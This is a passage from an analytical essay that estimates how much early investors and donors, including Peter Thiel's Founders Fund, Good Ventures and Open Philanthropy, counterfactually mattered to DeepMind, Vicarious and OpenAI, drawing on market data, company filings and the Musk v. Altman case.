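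But the objection treats the lab's need for later money as a need for particular later funders. The lab needed $500 million, but with many investors bidding, it didn't need the money from any one of them, which is why q is low in the table. The same test applies to founding money. If five other investors would gladly have taken the first investor's place, that investor deserves no special credit for coming first.

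Counterfactual credit can also add up to too little. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who would each have invented calculus without the other, so each gets zero credit. Its example of harm is closer to the replacement argument. Ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say they made no difference, because the other nine would have released it anyway.

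Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Each contributor's share is the average of what their arrival adds, taken over every possible order of arrival. In the case with three necessary contributors, whoever arrives last completes the lab and is credited with all twelve months. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets four months, and the shares add up to the correct total of twelve. If the lab instead needs only its founders and one of two willing seed investors, the founders get eight months and each investor gets two, including the one who paid nothing.

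That last result seems odd, and the shares depend on how one counts the contributors. If each of the four founders counts separately in the first case, there are six necessary contributors and the seed investor's share falls from four months to two. Sempere finds the same effect for a charity that sends vaccination reminders, whose share drops from 250,000 people to about 45,000 when the calculation treats the government as ten agencies instead of one contributor.

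The counterfactual is the right measure of whether a funder's absence would have changed anything, even though the effects it gives for individual funders do not add up to their combined effect. Using it requires deciding whose absence to consider. Suppose three donors who worry about AI risk would each give the invented lab its $2 million if the other two refused. The lab would still start on time if any one of them stayed away, but if all three did, the expected delay would be the full 5.7 months.

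## Who was paying for AI start-ups before the deep-learning boom?

Between 2010 and 2015, most private money for AI came from venture funds, which generally wanted a product, and from large technology companies, which hired researchers into their own teams. Only a few investors would pay for open-ended research on general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn most of what people can do. If one of them turned down a lab like DeepMind, investors who funded AI for advertising or lending were not much of an alternative.

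### Counting the market

The usual source for these years is CB Insights, a firm that tracks investment in private companies. Early in 2015, it reported that AI start-ups had raised $309 million in more than 40 deals during 2014, up 302% in a year, which implies about $77 million for 2013. It counted only "pure-play" companies, whose main business is developing AI. A year later, the firm published a series going back to 2010 that appears to use the same definition (CB Insights, 2016). In mid-2016, it released a wider count that added companies applying AI in fields such as health care, advertising and finance. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (Heires, 2015) quotes a much narrower count from the same firm.

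| What CB Insights counted | Start of the series | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count quoted by Heires | $14.9 million, 2 companies (2010) | Over $300 million, 16 companies | n/a |
| Pure-play companies, first count | n/a | $309 million, over 40 deals | n/a |
| Pure-play companies, later count | $45 million (2010) | $394 million, 60 deals | $310 million |
| Pure-play companies and firms that apply AI | About 70 deals (2011) | n/a | Nearly 400 deals |

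The later pure-play count totaled $967 million for the whole period. That leaves roughly $218 million for 2011, 2012 and 2013 combined, or about $73 million a year.

The two pure-play figures for 2014 differ by $85 million, probably because CB Insights learned of more deals afterwards. For example, it first counted 19 deals for the last quarter of 2015 but raised the number to 24 a few months later.

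The apparent dip in 2015 is mostly due to one large funding round the year before. Sentient Technologies raised $103.5 million in November 2014, and without that round the 2014 total would have been about $290 million, slightly below the 2015 total. CB Insights also counted fewer pure-play deals in 2015, though late additions may explain part of that.

On the wider definition there was no dip, and 2015 was a record year. But that count included Avant, a personal-loan company that uses machine learning (software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules). Avant raised $325 million in a single round in 2015, more than all the pure-play companies put together. Its investors were backing a lender, so their investment is very weak evidence about whether anybody would have paid for a research lab.

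The pure-play figures are therefore the better guide to what a lab could have raised, and the market was tiny: pure-play start-ups raised $45 million worldwide in 2010. The US government may have been spending more than that on AI research in universities. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) quotes a rough estimate that the National Science Foundation's main AI programme received $56 million in 2011.

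### What venture funds were buying

Even the pure-play companies mostly had something to sell. CB Insights said the ten best-funded were developing products ranging from AI assistants to machine-learning tools. Sentient, which topped the list with $144 million, had set out to apply AI to complex problems such as predicting financial markets and analysing medical data. By early 2016 it had launched an automated sales assistant for an online shoe shop. Horizons Ventures, which invested in Sentient's 2014 round, had also put the most money into DeepMind's last independent round.

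By 2014, however, a well-connected founder could apparently raise money for an AI start-up before having a product. Olcan Sercinoglu, who had worked at Google for much of the previous 13 years, raised $13.6 million in five months that year for his start-up Scaled Inference. He told the journalist Jack Clark that almost all the investors he approached were interested, and that many AI companies had raised significant sums "without any product plans". But Scaled Inference was working on software to predict things like which website a person would read next, which is much closer to a saleable product than general intelligence is. Sercinoglu was also raising money after Google had bought DeepMind, so his experience doesn't show what investors would have said in 2010.

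Some of this money came from large companies that invested in start-ups alongside the venture funds. CB Insights counted 21 such deals in 2014, worth $230 million, well over half of that year's pure-play total. The figure overstates what the companies paid, because it includes the full value of every round that any of them joined. Sentient's round, for example, counts in full because Tata Communications, an Indian telecoms company, took part.

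### Large companies and their own teams

Large technology companies were more interested in hiring AI researchers than in buying small stakes in start-ups. In 2011 Google began the project that became Google Brain, its deep-learning team. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and it was soon useful commercially. According to press coverage collected in Microsoft slides (2017), it cut the error rate of Google's voice recognition, and Microsoft researchers used it to translate spoken English into Mandarin in real time.

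In December 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Toronto, auctioned the company he had formed a few months earlier with two of his students. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, according to a blog run by the manufacturer 3M, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. That is about the total funding CB Insights counted for all pure-play AI start-ups worldwide in 2010. DeepMind, a start-up with no product, was competing for researchers against some of the richest companies in the world.

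Facebook formed a deep-learning group in September 2013 and announced in December that Yann LeCun of New York University would run its laboratory. Amazon set up a machine-learning lab with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, according to a post by Braun (2014). *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (MIT Technology Review, 2014) cites an estimate by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, that there were only about 50 experts in the field worldwide, many of them still students. It also quotes the head of Microsoft Research as saying that such experts commanded seven-figure salaries.

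By 2013, several very rich companies wanted to hire the same people that an independent lab would need. That is a reason to lower L, the setback to the field if a lab never exists, but it is only weak evidence that somebody else would have funded the lab itself. Bengio said industry wanted to apply deep learning "to the tasks that they want to solve", which he thought was still far from true AI.

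When DeepMind started in 2010, Google Brain did not exist and Facebook would not open its AI lab for another three years. A researcher who wanted to work on general intelligence had far fewer corporate employers to choose from in 2010 than in 2014.

### Vicarious

Vicarious is probably the best comparison with DeepMind, because it started in the same year, had similar ambitions and shared some investors. D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded it in California in 2010 to build software based on the principles of the human brain. Phoenix had been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm. George had co-founded Numenta, an older company with a similar approach, with Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, and had been its chief technology officer.

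Founders Fund led Vicarious's first institutional round and Dustin Moskovitz took part, as The Next Web reported in *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others to develop image recognition* (2012). Investors put in only about $1.2 million in 2010.

In August 2012 Vicarious raised a $15 million Series A, the largest early-stage round that CB Insights recorded for a pure-play AI company that year. The lead investor was Good Ventures, which the company's announcement (Vicarious, 2012) describes as a for-profit firm that would donate all its earnings to Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation of the same name. Founders Fund also joined the round, along with another investment firm and two of the company's angel investors, and Moskovitz took a seat on the board.

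It is debatable how mission-driven this money was. An investor who intends to give away the profits still wants profits, and may want them more. But Moskovitz said the technology could "improve all lives and revolutionize every industry", and Tuna said it was essential "that the right people bring this technology into the world". Neither mentioned danger, though someone worried about AI might give a reason similar to Tuna's for backing a lab. "Mission-linked" seems a fair description of the Good Ventures money, but it would be a stretch to say that concern about AI risk explains it.

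The investors backed Vicarious even though it expected its first product, a system for recognising objects, to take three or four years. Phoenix argued that companies that commercialise early end up with narrow technology. George thought human-like intelligence was 15 years away, which is longer than the life of a typical venture fund.

More conventional money followed. In 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to check that a visitor is human. Early in 2014 it raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Formation 8. The investors included Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the actor Ashton Kutcher. VentureBeat reported that the company still did not expect a profit for several years. Robohub's *ABB invests in AI startup Vicarious* (2014) reports that the engineering group ABB added $12 million in November because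 it wanted better software for robots. Samsung's venture arm invested in 2015. In 2017 Khosla Ventures led a $50 million round, which brought the total to $122 million according to Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots*.

So mainstream investors did eventually fund a lab of this kind. They might have done so in 2012 without Good Ventures, as the replacement argument requires. Or the Series A might have made Vicarious worth investing in, by paying for work such as the CAPTCHA system and by showing that serious people believed in the company. The 2014 round also came within weeks of Google's purchase of DeepMind, which might have attracted investors regardless of who had funded Vicarious for the previous two years.

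The record doesn't show which of these explanations is right. But Founders Fund already knew the company and joined the Series A, so it was an obvious candidate to lead the round in Good Ventures' place, perhaps for less money. Without Good Ventures, it seems unlikely that Vicarious would have shut down in 2012, but quite likely that it would have raised less than $15 million.

The small number of willing investors is at least as important. Founders Fund and Musk each invested in both DeepMind and Vicarious. Moskovitz invested in Vicarious, and his foundation later funded OpenAI. When the same few people fund most of the labs of a certain kind, one of them can often replace another in a single round. But they offer little protection against a general loss of interest, because if one or two of them changed their minds, several labs would be affected at once.

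### Money without a frontier lab

Vicarious's later history reflects less well on its investors. By 2017 the company said it aimed to build artificial general intelligence for robots, and Phoenix was talking about machines that could pack boxes in warehouses and help prepare food. Sceptics pointed out to Axios that it had published few papers and released no product in seven years. Phoenix replied that the company had always planned to build commercial products and was about to begin field tests with customers.

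In April 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced it was buying the Vicarious business. Phoenix and a team of engineers went to Intrinsic, while George and a smaller group joined DeepMind. Vicarious had raised $250 million by then, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022), but the companies did not disclose the price, so outsiders can't tell whether the investors got their money back. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 293*, described Vicarious as a lab that had spent "the better part of a decade trying to build superintelligence".

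By the end of 2014 Vicarious had raised about $72 million, more than DeepMind appears to have raised as an independent company. A shortage of early money therefore can't explain why DeepMind became a frontier lab and Vicarious did not. Clark described Vicarious and Numenta as taking more inspiration from the brain than most AI companies did. That may be one reason, because the cruder neural networks that Google and DeepMind used improved enormously with more data and computing power. Bengio also estimated that DeepMind employed about a dozen of the world's 50 or so deep-learning experts.

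The comparison is fair only up to January 2014. After that, DeepMind had Google's money and computers, while Vicarious had to keep raising funds from investors who increasingly wanted robots. With a comparable budget, Vicarious might have changed its methods or hired more of the leading researchers. Still, $250 million over about 12 years was not enough by itself to make Vicarious a frontier lab. Sentient had more money than any other company on CB Insights' pure-play list and did not become a frontier lab either. Numenta was also pursuing general intelligence, and it started before both DeepMind and Vicarious.

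These cases partly correct for looking only at labs that succeeded. Moskovitz backed Vicarious as well as later frontier labs, and when he made each investment he could not have known which would matter. The hypothetical lab in the previous section had an expected setback of 5.7 months without its seed investor, assuming the lab would go on to advance the field. If only one such lab in four does, and the other three make no difference to anyone else, the figure falls to about 1.4 months. An early investor can be essential to a lab and still have little expected effect on AI progress, because most such labs never advance the field.

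## Did DeepMind depend on its first backers?

DeepMind probably would not have started in 2010 without Peter Thiel's money. Thiel was not among the investors worried about AI risk, who supplied very little of what DeepMind raised before Google bought it. People in their circle may have contributed more by introducing the founders to Thiel.

### How the founders reached Thiel

By 2010 Demis Hassabis had designed video games, closed his own games studio and taken a PhD in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he met Shane Legg. He wanted to build a general intelligence and had no product in mind that might repay an investor. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, which Thiel funded. He gave a talk there in August 2010 mainly to get a minute with Thiel.

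Legg already knew people in the Summit's circle. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, according to a New York Times report relayed by Business Insider, so before a party at Thiel's home he prepared a remark about how the bishop and the knight have the same nominal value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman the next day.

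Thiel needed little persuading about the goal. At the 2009 Summit he had said his biggest fear was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive, nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn feared. But he objected to the company being in London. According to Pulse, Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. The founders eventually talked him out of the move.

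### Who bought shares, and when

The dates in the table come from Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, part of the UK's public register of companies. Hodson gives the first sum. The other two are estimates based on DeepMind Technologies' *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014), which show the growth in share premium, the amount that shareholders paid above the tiny face value of their shares.

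| New shares issued | Approximate sum | Investors included |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 and February 2011 | £2 million | Founders Fund (£1.4 million), David Gammon |
| December 2011 to the end of 2012 | £15 million | Tallinn's fund |
| March to December 2013 | £25 million | Horizons Ventures, Founders Fund, Tallinn's fund |

At the exchange rates of the time, this comes to roughly $65 million.

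Founders Fund invested about $2.3 million in December 2010. According to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which draws on Mallaby's book, this bought nearly half of DeepMind. But the shareholder list in Companies House's *Annual Return* (2011) shows that three Founders Fund entities held 2,471,998 of 6,383,752 shares, or 39%, in September 2011. All the preferred shares that DeepMind Technologies had issued by then, including those held by smaller investors, made up 47% of the total, so "nearly half" may refer to the whole round. If the fund paid $2.3 million for 39%, DeepMind was worth about $6 million.

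Gammon, an angel investor, had told the founders he was ready to invest, but they first had to pitch to his wife and three sons, the youngest of whom was 14. The family voted unanimously in favour. By September 2011, Gammon's firm, Rockspring, held about a tenth of the shares.

Gammon also sat on the board for ten months. According to DeepMind Technologies' *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts*, the directors from about April to December 2011 were Hassabis, Gammon and Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, and Legg and Suleyman did not join until 23 December. This is hard to reconcile with the company's later statement that the founders always held a board majority, unless Hassabis had extra votes.

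Tallinn was not one of DeepMind's original funders, although people often name him as one alongside Thiel. He says that he did not take part in the first round, and that his investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. The filings fit his account, since he joined the board on the day Gammon left, five days before DeepMind issued its next shares. Founders Fund still owned more than a quarter of DeepMind at the sale. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* nonetheless listed Founders Fund, Elon Musk's trust and Tallinn together as small investors.

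Even if nobody else had wanted Tallinn's shares, DeepMind would have lost only about two months of funding at its 2013 rate of spending, by a rough calculation. His one per cent stake was about 164,000 shares. Between September 2011 and the sale, the company issued about ten million shares for £39 million, an average of roughly £4 each. Some of those probably went cheaply to staff, so outside investors must have paid more, and Tallinn's fund may have spent about £1 million. DeepMind spent around £6 million in 2013, judging by the difference between what it raised and the rise in its cash. Tallinn did, however, get a board seat and keep it until the sale, which is unusual for such a small shareholder.

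### Was any other money available in 2010?

Investors other than Founders Fund supplied about £600,000 of DeepMind's first £2 million, so Mallaby's claim that in 2010 "there was no other capital available" can't be literally true. But some of those investors may have waited for Founders Fund to invest first. DeepMind issued a second batch of shares in February 2011, two months after the first, and Gammon became a director that same week. If the smaller investors came in partly because Founders Fund had, less than £600,000 would have been available without it.

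The founders gave up 47% of the company for less than $3 million, which is some evidence that they had few alternatives. But DeepMind had no product, and a prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that his idea was "just nonsense", so even rival bidders might have insisted on a low price. The founders also got Thiel to drop his condition about moving, which suggests that he was keen or that they were prepared to walk away.

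Mallaby's account depends heavily on Hassabis, whom he interviewed for more than thirty hours, according to the publisher's description of *The Infinity Machine* (2026) on the website of Mallaby's employer, the Council on Foreign Relations. Founders often remember their early days as a narrow escape. Hassabis also told Mallaby, "I couldn't have got this off the ground without David Gammon", which conflicts with the idea that only Thiel mattered. Both men may have been necessary, in which case each was counterfactually responsible for the whole lab. Or Hassabis may have been thanking Gammon for help and encouragement as much as for money.

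Data on the whole market are better evidence because they don't rely on anyone's memory. Very little private money went into AI start-ups anywhere in 2010, and Vicarious, the closest comparison, raised only about half as much that year as Founders Fund alone put into DeepMind. Founders Fund also led Vicarious's first institutional round. There is no sign of a second fund with Thiel's tastes in either company's early fundraising, though one may have existed. The share of the money that others would have supplied, r, was probably well below half for the first six months.

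### The promise that Founders Fund withdrew

By 2013 DeepMind was training software to play old Atari video games using only the pixels and the score. The research was useful, and it also appealed to investors who had grown up with the games. Hassabis hoped to raise $65 million in a Series C. Founders Fund, the anchor investor, had promised $10 million but withdrew when the round was nearly complete, according to Blockworks. Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, and DeepMind nearly missed payroll.

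Even if a substitute replaced the full $10 million, Founders Fund's withdrawal may have shrunk the round. DeepMind's accounts imply that it raised only about £25 million in 2013, or roughly $40 million, so the figure of just over $25 million quoted for its last independent round was probably in pounds. If other investors had been about to supply the remaining $55 million, the withdrawal cost the company about $25 million, two and a half times what Founders Fund had promised. In that case r was about −1.5, because another $15 million depended on the fund's promise. If the others had never firmly committed, r could have been close to 1.

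The accounts of this round also conflict. Founders Fund had withdrawn $10 million, yet it was still the second-largest investor in DeepMind's last round. It may have refused to lead the round and then followed Horizons Ventures, which invested the most and is the most likely substitute. Or Founders Fund may have withdrawn the money at an earlier stage of the fundraising. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history dates Thiel's loss of interest to late 2012.

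The payroll story is doubtful too, at least for 2013. DeepMind Technologies had £13.7 million in cash at the start of that year and £32 million at the end. Since it spent only about £6 million that year, it could have paid its staff into 2014 without any new investors. Hodson also writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. A near miss would make more sense in late 2011, after a year of operating on £2 million, but that was before the second round, not the third. Hassabis spoke of "getting close to a situation where you're going to run out of money", which could mean that cash was running low rather than that the company nearly missed payroll.

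Timing is another reason to be careful with the substitute as evidence. According to Companies House, DeepMind's last recorded share issue before the sale was on 2 December 2013, less than eight weeks before Google's executives replaced its directors. Hassabis had spent much of that year negotiating with Google. Anyone who invested at that stage may have been betting on a quick sale, so their willingness to invest is little evidence of whether they would have supported an independent lab for years.

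### Buyers in 2013

Google tried to buy DeepMind in 2012 and failed, according to a Forbes report that MrWeb cites. Later Alan Eustace, a Google executive, emailed Hassabis to say that Google's co-founder, Larry Page, had named him as someone doing revolutionary work. Page apparently knew of DeepMind because Musk had boasted to him about investing in it. Musk's stake was small, and his boast may have affected DeepMind's future more than his money did.

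Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also made a bid, but he looked less able to pay for the computing power DeepMind wanted, especially without Thiel's support. Reports of the price Google paid range from about $400 million to the $650 million that Mallaby gives. Another buyer could have replaced Google, though DeepMind might have had to accept different terms, including on the safety board that Google promised.

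None of this shows that Thiel was replaceable three years earlier, because Google and Facebook wanted a team and an Atari-playing program that investors had paid for. In 2010, DeepMind would have had only three founders and a plan to offer them.

With Google's money, DeepMind spent £44.3 million on payroll and related costs in 2015, according to Pulse. That was more than it had raised from investors in all its time as an independent company. Its £32 million in the bank would have lasted about five years at the 2013 rate of spending, but less than nine months at the 2015 payroll. DeepMind could have survived without a buyer, but to grow that fast it would have needed far more money from investors than they had ever put in.

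They might have done so eventually. The same *Book review* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later managed to raise enough as independent companies, though with difficulty. Some years after the sale, the investor Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind leave Google, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, but the plan came to nothing. In both cases, AI was much easier to finance than it had been in 2013. Hassabis was also tired of fundraising and told Mallaby that he wanted to go to Google, get a lot of computers and solve intelligence.

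### If Thiel had said no

The founders could have begun with less money, perhaps £600,000 from Gammon and the other small investors, which would have paid a few people for a year. But DeepMind did not present its Atari results until December 2013, and a smaller team would have taken longer. The company would also have had to raise money again during 2011, with little to show and no well-known investor to vouch for it.

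The founders might instead have waited. The market had improved by the second half of 2012, when Vicarious raised its Series A and Google won the auction for Geoffrey Hinton's company. A founder as persuasive as Hassabis could probably have raised a first round then, about two years late. But he would have been competing with Google for researchers, and soon with Facebook too. Hodson suggests that moving early to hire and keep the best people was perhaps DeepMind's greatest achievement, and a later start would have lost the company much of that advantage.

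They might also have stayed at UCL, where Hassabis and Legg had both been researchers. A university group could have worked on the same ideas, and both would have kept the freedom to publish. But the group would have depended on grants, and the experts reviewing its applications might well have agreed with the researcher who called the idea nonsense. Academic groups also tend to lose their best students to better-paid jobs, which became a serious problem once the technology companies began hiring.

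Finally, Google could have hired the founders. This was unlikely in 2010, since Google did not begin its own deep-learning project until 2011, but quite plausible by 2013. The founders would then have had Google's computers about as early as they did in reality. But without a trained team that had worked together for three years, or a rival offer from Facebook, they would have had much less power to insist on their own research programme. Google might not have noticed them at all, because Page heard about DeepMind from one of its shareholders.

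Given these possibilities, q, the chance that the lab never exists, might be between 0.3 and 0.6. If DeepMind did start later, the delay would have been about two years. With these figures and the earlier model's invented values for the effect on the field (L of 12 months and s of 0.25), the expected setback without Thiel is 7.8 months at the lower value of q and 9.6 at the higher one. The two are close because, in this model, a two-year delay sets the field back half as much as the lab never existing.

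The result depends much more on L. If losing DeepMind would have delayed the field by only six months, the expected setback is six months whatever the value of q. But OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind, so without DeepMind they might not have started OpenAI, at least in 2015. If that raises L to 24 months, the expected setback is between 11 and 17 months. L should be low if Google would soon have made the same discoveries, but high if DeepMind started the race between the labs.

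### The money and the introduction

That estimate is for the absence of Thiel's money, and Thiel wanted AI to arrive sooner. The first round contained no known EA-linked money, so the movement's donors deserve neither credit nor blame for it, but the people who introduced Hassabis to Thiel may deserve some. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded. Altman had no part in the deal, so his remark is mostly evidence of what people in the industry believed, but Mallaby's account supports the claim that Yudkowsky helped with the introduction.

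Hassabis probably didn't need Yudkowsky to introduce him to Thiel. He had been preparing to meet Thiel for a year, was speaking at a conference Thiel funded, and was at a party in Thiel's house, so he could have approached Thiel himself and talked about chess. If he had a 70% chance of winning Thiel over without Yudkowsky's help, the introduction accounts for 30% of the 7.8 to 9.6 months above, or between two and three months. The introduction cost nothing, and it would still have contributed far more than Tallinn's later investment probably did.

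The Summit would have been harder to replace. Hassabis needed a year to get in, even though Legg knew people there, and it is hard to think of another event in 2010 where a London neuroscientist could meet a rich Californian who already took general intelligence seriously. Yudkowsky's community had created that audience, with Thiel paying for much of it, so Thiel also deserves some of the credit for the conference. The replacement argument is about whether other investors would have paid, so it doesn't cover this kind of influence. Someone can accept it in full for Tallinn's 1% and still think that people who feared advanced AI helped DeepMind start sooner.

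## Did OpenAI need its early donors?

OpenAI started more than a year before Open Philanthropy's grant and would probably have survived without it. But the grant covered about a third of the lab's spending in 2017, and it came a few months before Elon Musk, the largest donor, stopped his regular gifts. Without Musk's money, OpenAI might have started much smaller or not at all.

### The billion-dollar pledge

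When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the founders, had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Elon Musk told them by email to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. By OpenAI's count, the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

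The lab's tax filings give nearly the same total. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* shows donations of $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018, $33.6 million in 2019, $2.7 million in 2020 and almost nothing in 2021. The six-year total was $133.2 million, or 13% of the pledge. YC Research, one of the named backers, never gave anything, according to TechStory.

OpenAI said at the launch that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the next few years, so the shortfall alone doesn't show that donors broke their word. The pledge may also have helped OpenAI recruit even while it was unpaid. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises the founders' emails, including one in which Musk wrote that the point of the launch announcement was to attract the best researchers. A lab with a billion dollars behind it looks like a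 safer employer than one with a hundred million. But the figure may have put off donors who thought OpenAI already had all it needed.

Two donors, Musk and Open Philanthropy, apparently provided about nine-tenths of OpenAI's donations in 2016 and 2017. According to Brockman's private notes, quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk was complaining by November 2017 that he hadn't expected to supply 70% of the cash, and that people named on OpenAI's website had not contributed. The tax filings make his complaint believable. Donations in those two years came to $47 million, and 70% of that is about $33 million. If Open Philanthropy paid its first $10 million on schedule, it supplied another 21%, which leaves about $4 million from everybody else.

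### Musk's lawsuit

Many of these documents became public because Musk sued. According to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), his 2024 lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million and then abandoning the non-profit's purpose in order to make money. When the case went to trial in April 2026, Musk testified that he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms". Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) points out that he had claimed $100 million in a 2023 post. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts his contributions at about $44 million.

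On 18 May the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

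So the court never decided how much OpenAI owed to Musk's money. His expert witness estimated that $78.8 billion to $134.5 billion of OpenAI's and Microsoft's gains could fairly be attributed to Musk's contributions, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a summary of the court papers. But that estimate divides credit among contributors, so it doesn't tell us what would have happened if Musk had given nothing.

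Both sides also had reasons to slant their testimony. Musk gained from seeming indispensable, while OpenAI had to justify its for-profit arm and gained from showing that donations could never have paid for its plans. Emails, notes and accounts from the time are more reliable evidence, although people negotiating over control of a lab slant those too.

### The size of Open Philanthropy's grant

Open Philanthropy gave its $30 million mainly to form a close partnership with OpenAI, one of the few leading labs outside universities and government that were explicitly trying to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. Its advisers thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. Open Philanthropy expected that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence on events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Holden Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI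 about once a week and to argue for safety research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were already close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant. The ties are a reason to be cautious about its judgement of OpenAI, but they also mean it probably knew the lab better than most outside donors.

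A donor who mainly wants a partnership may not care much whether someone else would have supplied the money. The money still had an effect, and how big it looks depends on what you compare it with. The table assumes that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each of the three years.

| Comparison | Total | Grant money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of December 2015 | $1 billion | $30 million | 3% |
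| Donations received, 2016 to 2021 | $133.2 million | $30 million | 23% |
| The same, without Musk's $38 million | $95.2 million | $30 million | 32% |
| Donations received in 2017 | $33.2 million | $10 million | 30% |
| Spending in 2017 | $28.7 million | $10 million | 35% |
| Spending in 2018 | $51.5 million | $10 million | 19% |

The 3% figure is the least useful because OpenAI couldn't pay salaries with a pledge. Yearly spending is the best comparison for judging how long the money could fund OpenAI. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was comfortable with the proportion of OpenAI's funding it was providing, but it didn't publish that proportion. It may have expected money from other donors that never came.

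At the 2017 rate of spending, about $2.4 million a month, $30 million would have lasted 12 or 13 months. At the 2018 rate of $4.3 million a month, it would have lasted seven. The $10 million paid for 2017 covered about four months of that year's spending, and the $10 million for 2018 covered a little over two. The non-profit's accounts can't be used to estimate spending in 2019, because most of it moved to a new company that year. If spending didn't fall, the last payment covered at most about two more months, for a total of just under nine.

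The true pattern may have been more concentrated. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of the 2018 tax filing, mentions a $20 million donation pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. The filing doesn't name the donor, but $20 million is exactly what remained of Open Philanthropy's grant after the first payment. If this was the same money, the grant covered 39% of OpenAI's spending in 2018. But it may equally have been another donor's pledge of the same round sum.

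### Two views of what the money changed

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, thinks that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised its next money sooner and set up its for-profit arm earlier. He says the original donors might also have given more. He reached this view after rereading messages from around 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. That gives him better information than his critics have, but he is also an interested party, since they say his money sped up a dangerous technology.

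Moskovitz also recalls that Altman was not desperate for the grant. Altman seemed more like someone inviting a friend to join in, who wouldn't mind if the friend declined. This is some evidence that OpenAI thought it had other sources of funding. But Altman may have been relying on Musk at the time, and founders have reason to seem relaxed when they are seeking money.

Another commenter in the same forum thread compared frontier AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which represents a result impressive enough to attract far more money. A lab with more money can make more draws before its cash runs out. OpenAI's researchers couldn't know in 2017 which experiments would succeed, so a smaller budget might have led them to give up on an approach one attempt too early.

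With these made-up numbers, the $103 million from everyone except Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI a 65% chance of at least one winning ball. Adding Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant raises the chance to 74%. If others would have replaced half the grant, the gain shrinks from nine percentage points to about four. If OpenAI could have drawn on the whole $1 billion, it was almost certain to win anyway, so the grant made practically no difference.

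The commenter accepted that last point, and Moskovitz relied on it to argue that OpenAI should have been able to call on "up to $1B" from its original funders, including Musk. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the pledged money was actually available, and the record from 2017 shows that most of it was not.

Moskovitz has a better answer from his time on the board of Vicarious, which was a pure research lab for most of its life. He watched it raise many rounds, and says this took someone "getting excited about the story" along with smaller signs of progress. He also asks why OpenAI would have needed a result worth $1 billion. To replace the grant, it only had to raise $30 million, at any valuation, and keep going until it had something more impressive.

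Vicarious is a fair comparison in one respect, because its rounds of $15 million to $50 million were about the size of the gap. But Vicarious sold shares, whereas OpenAI in 2017 could only ask for donations. Investors who are excited by a story and hope to make a hundred times their money are much easier to find than donors. To sell shares, OpenAI would first have had to set up a for-profit company, which it tried and failed to do in the autumn of 2017.

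### The shortage of 2017

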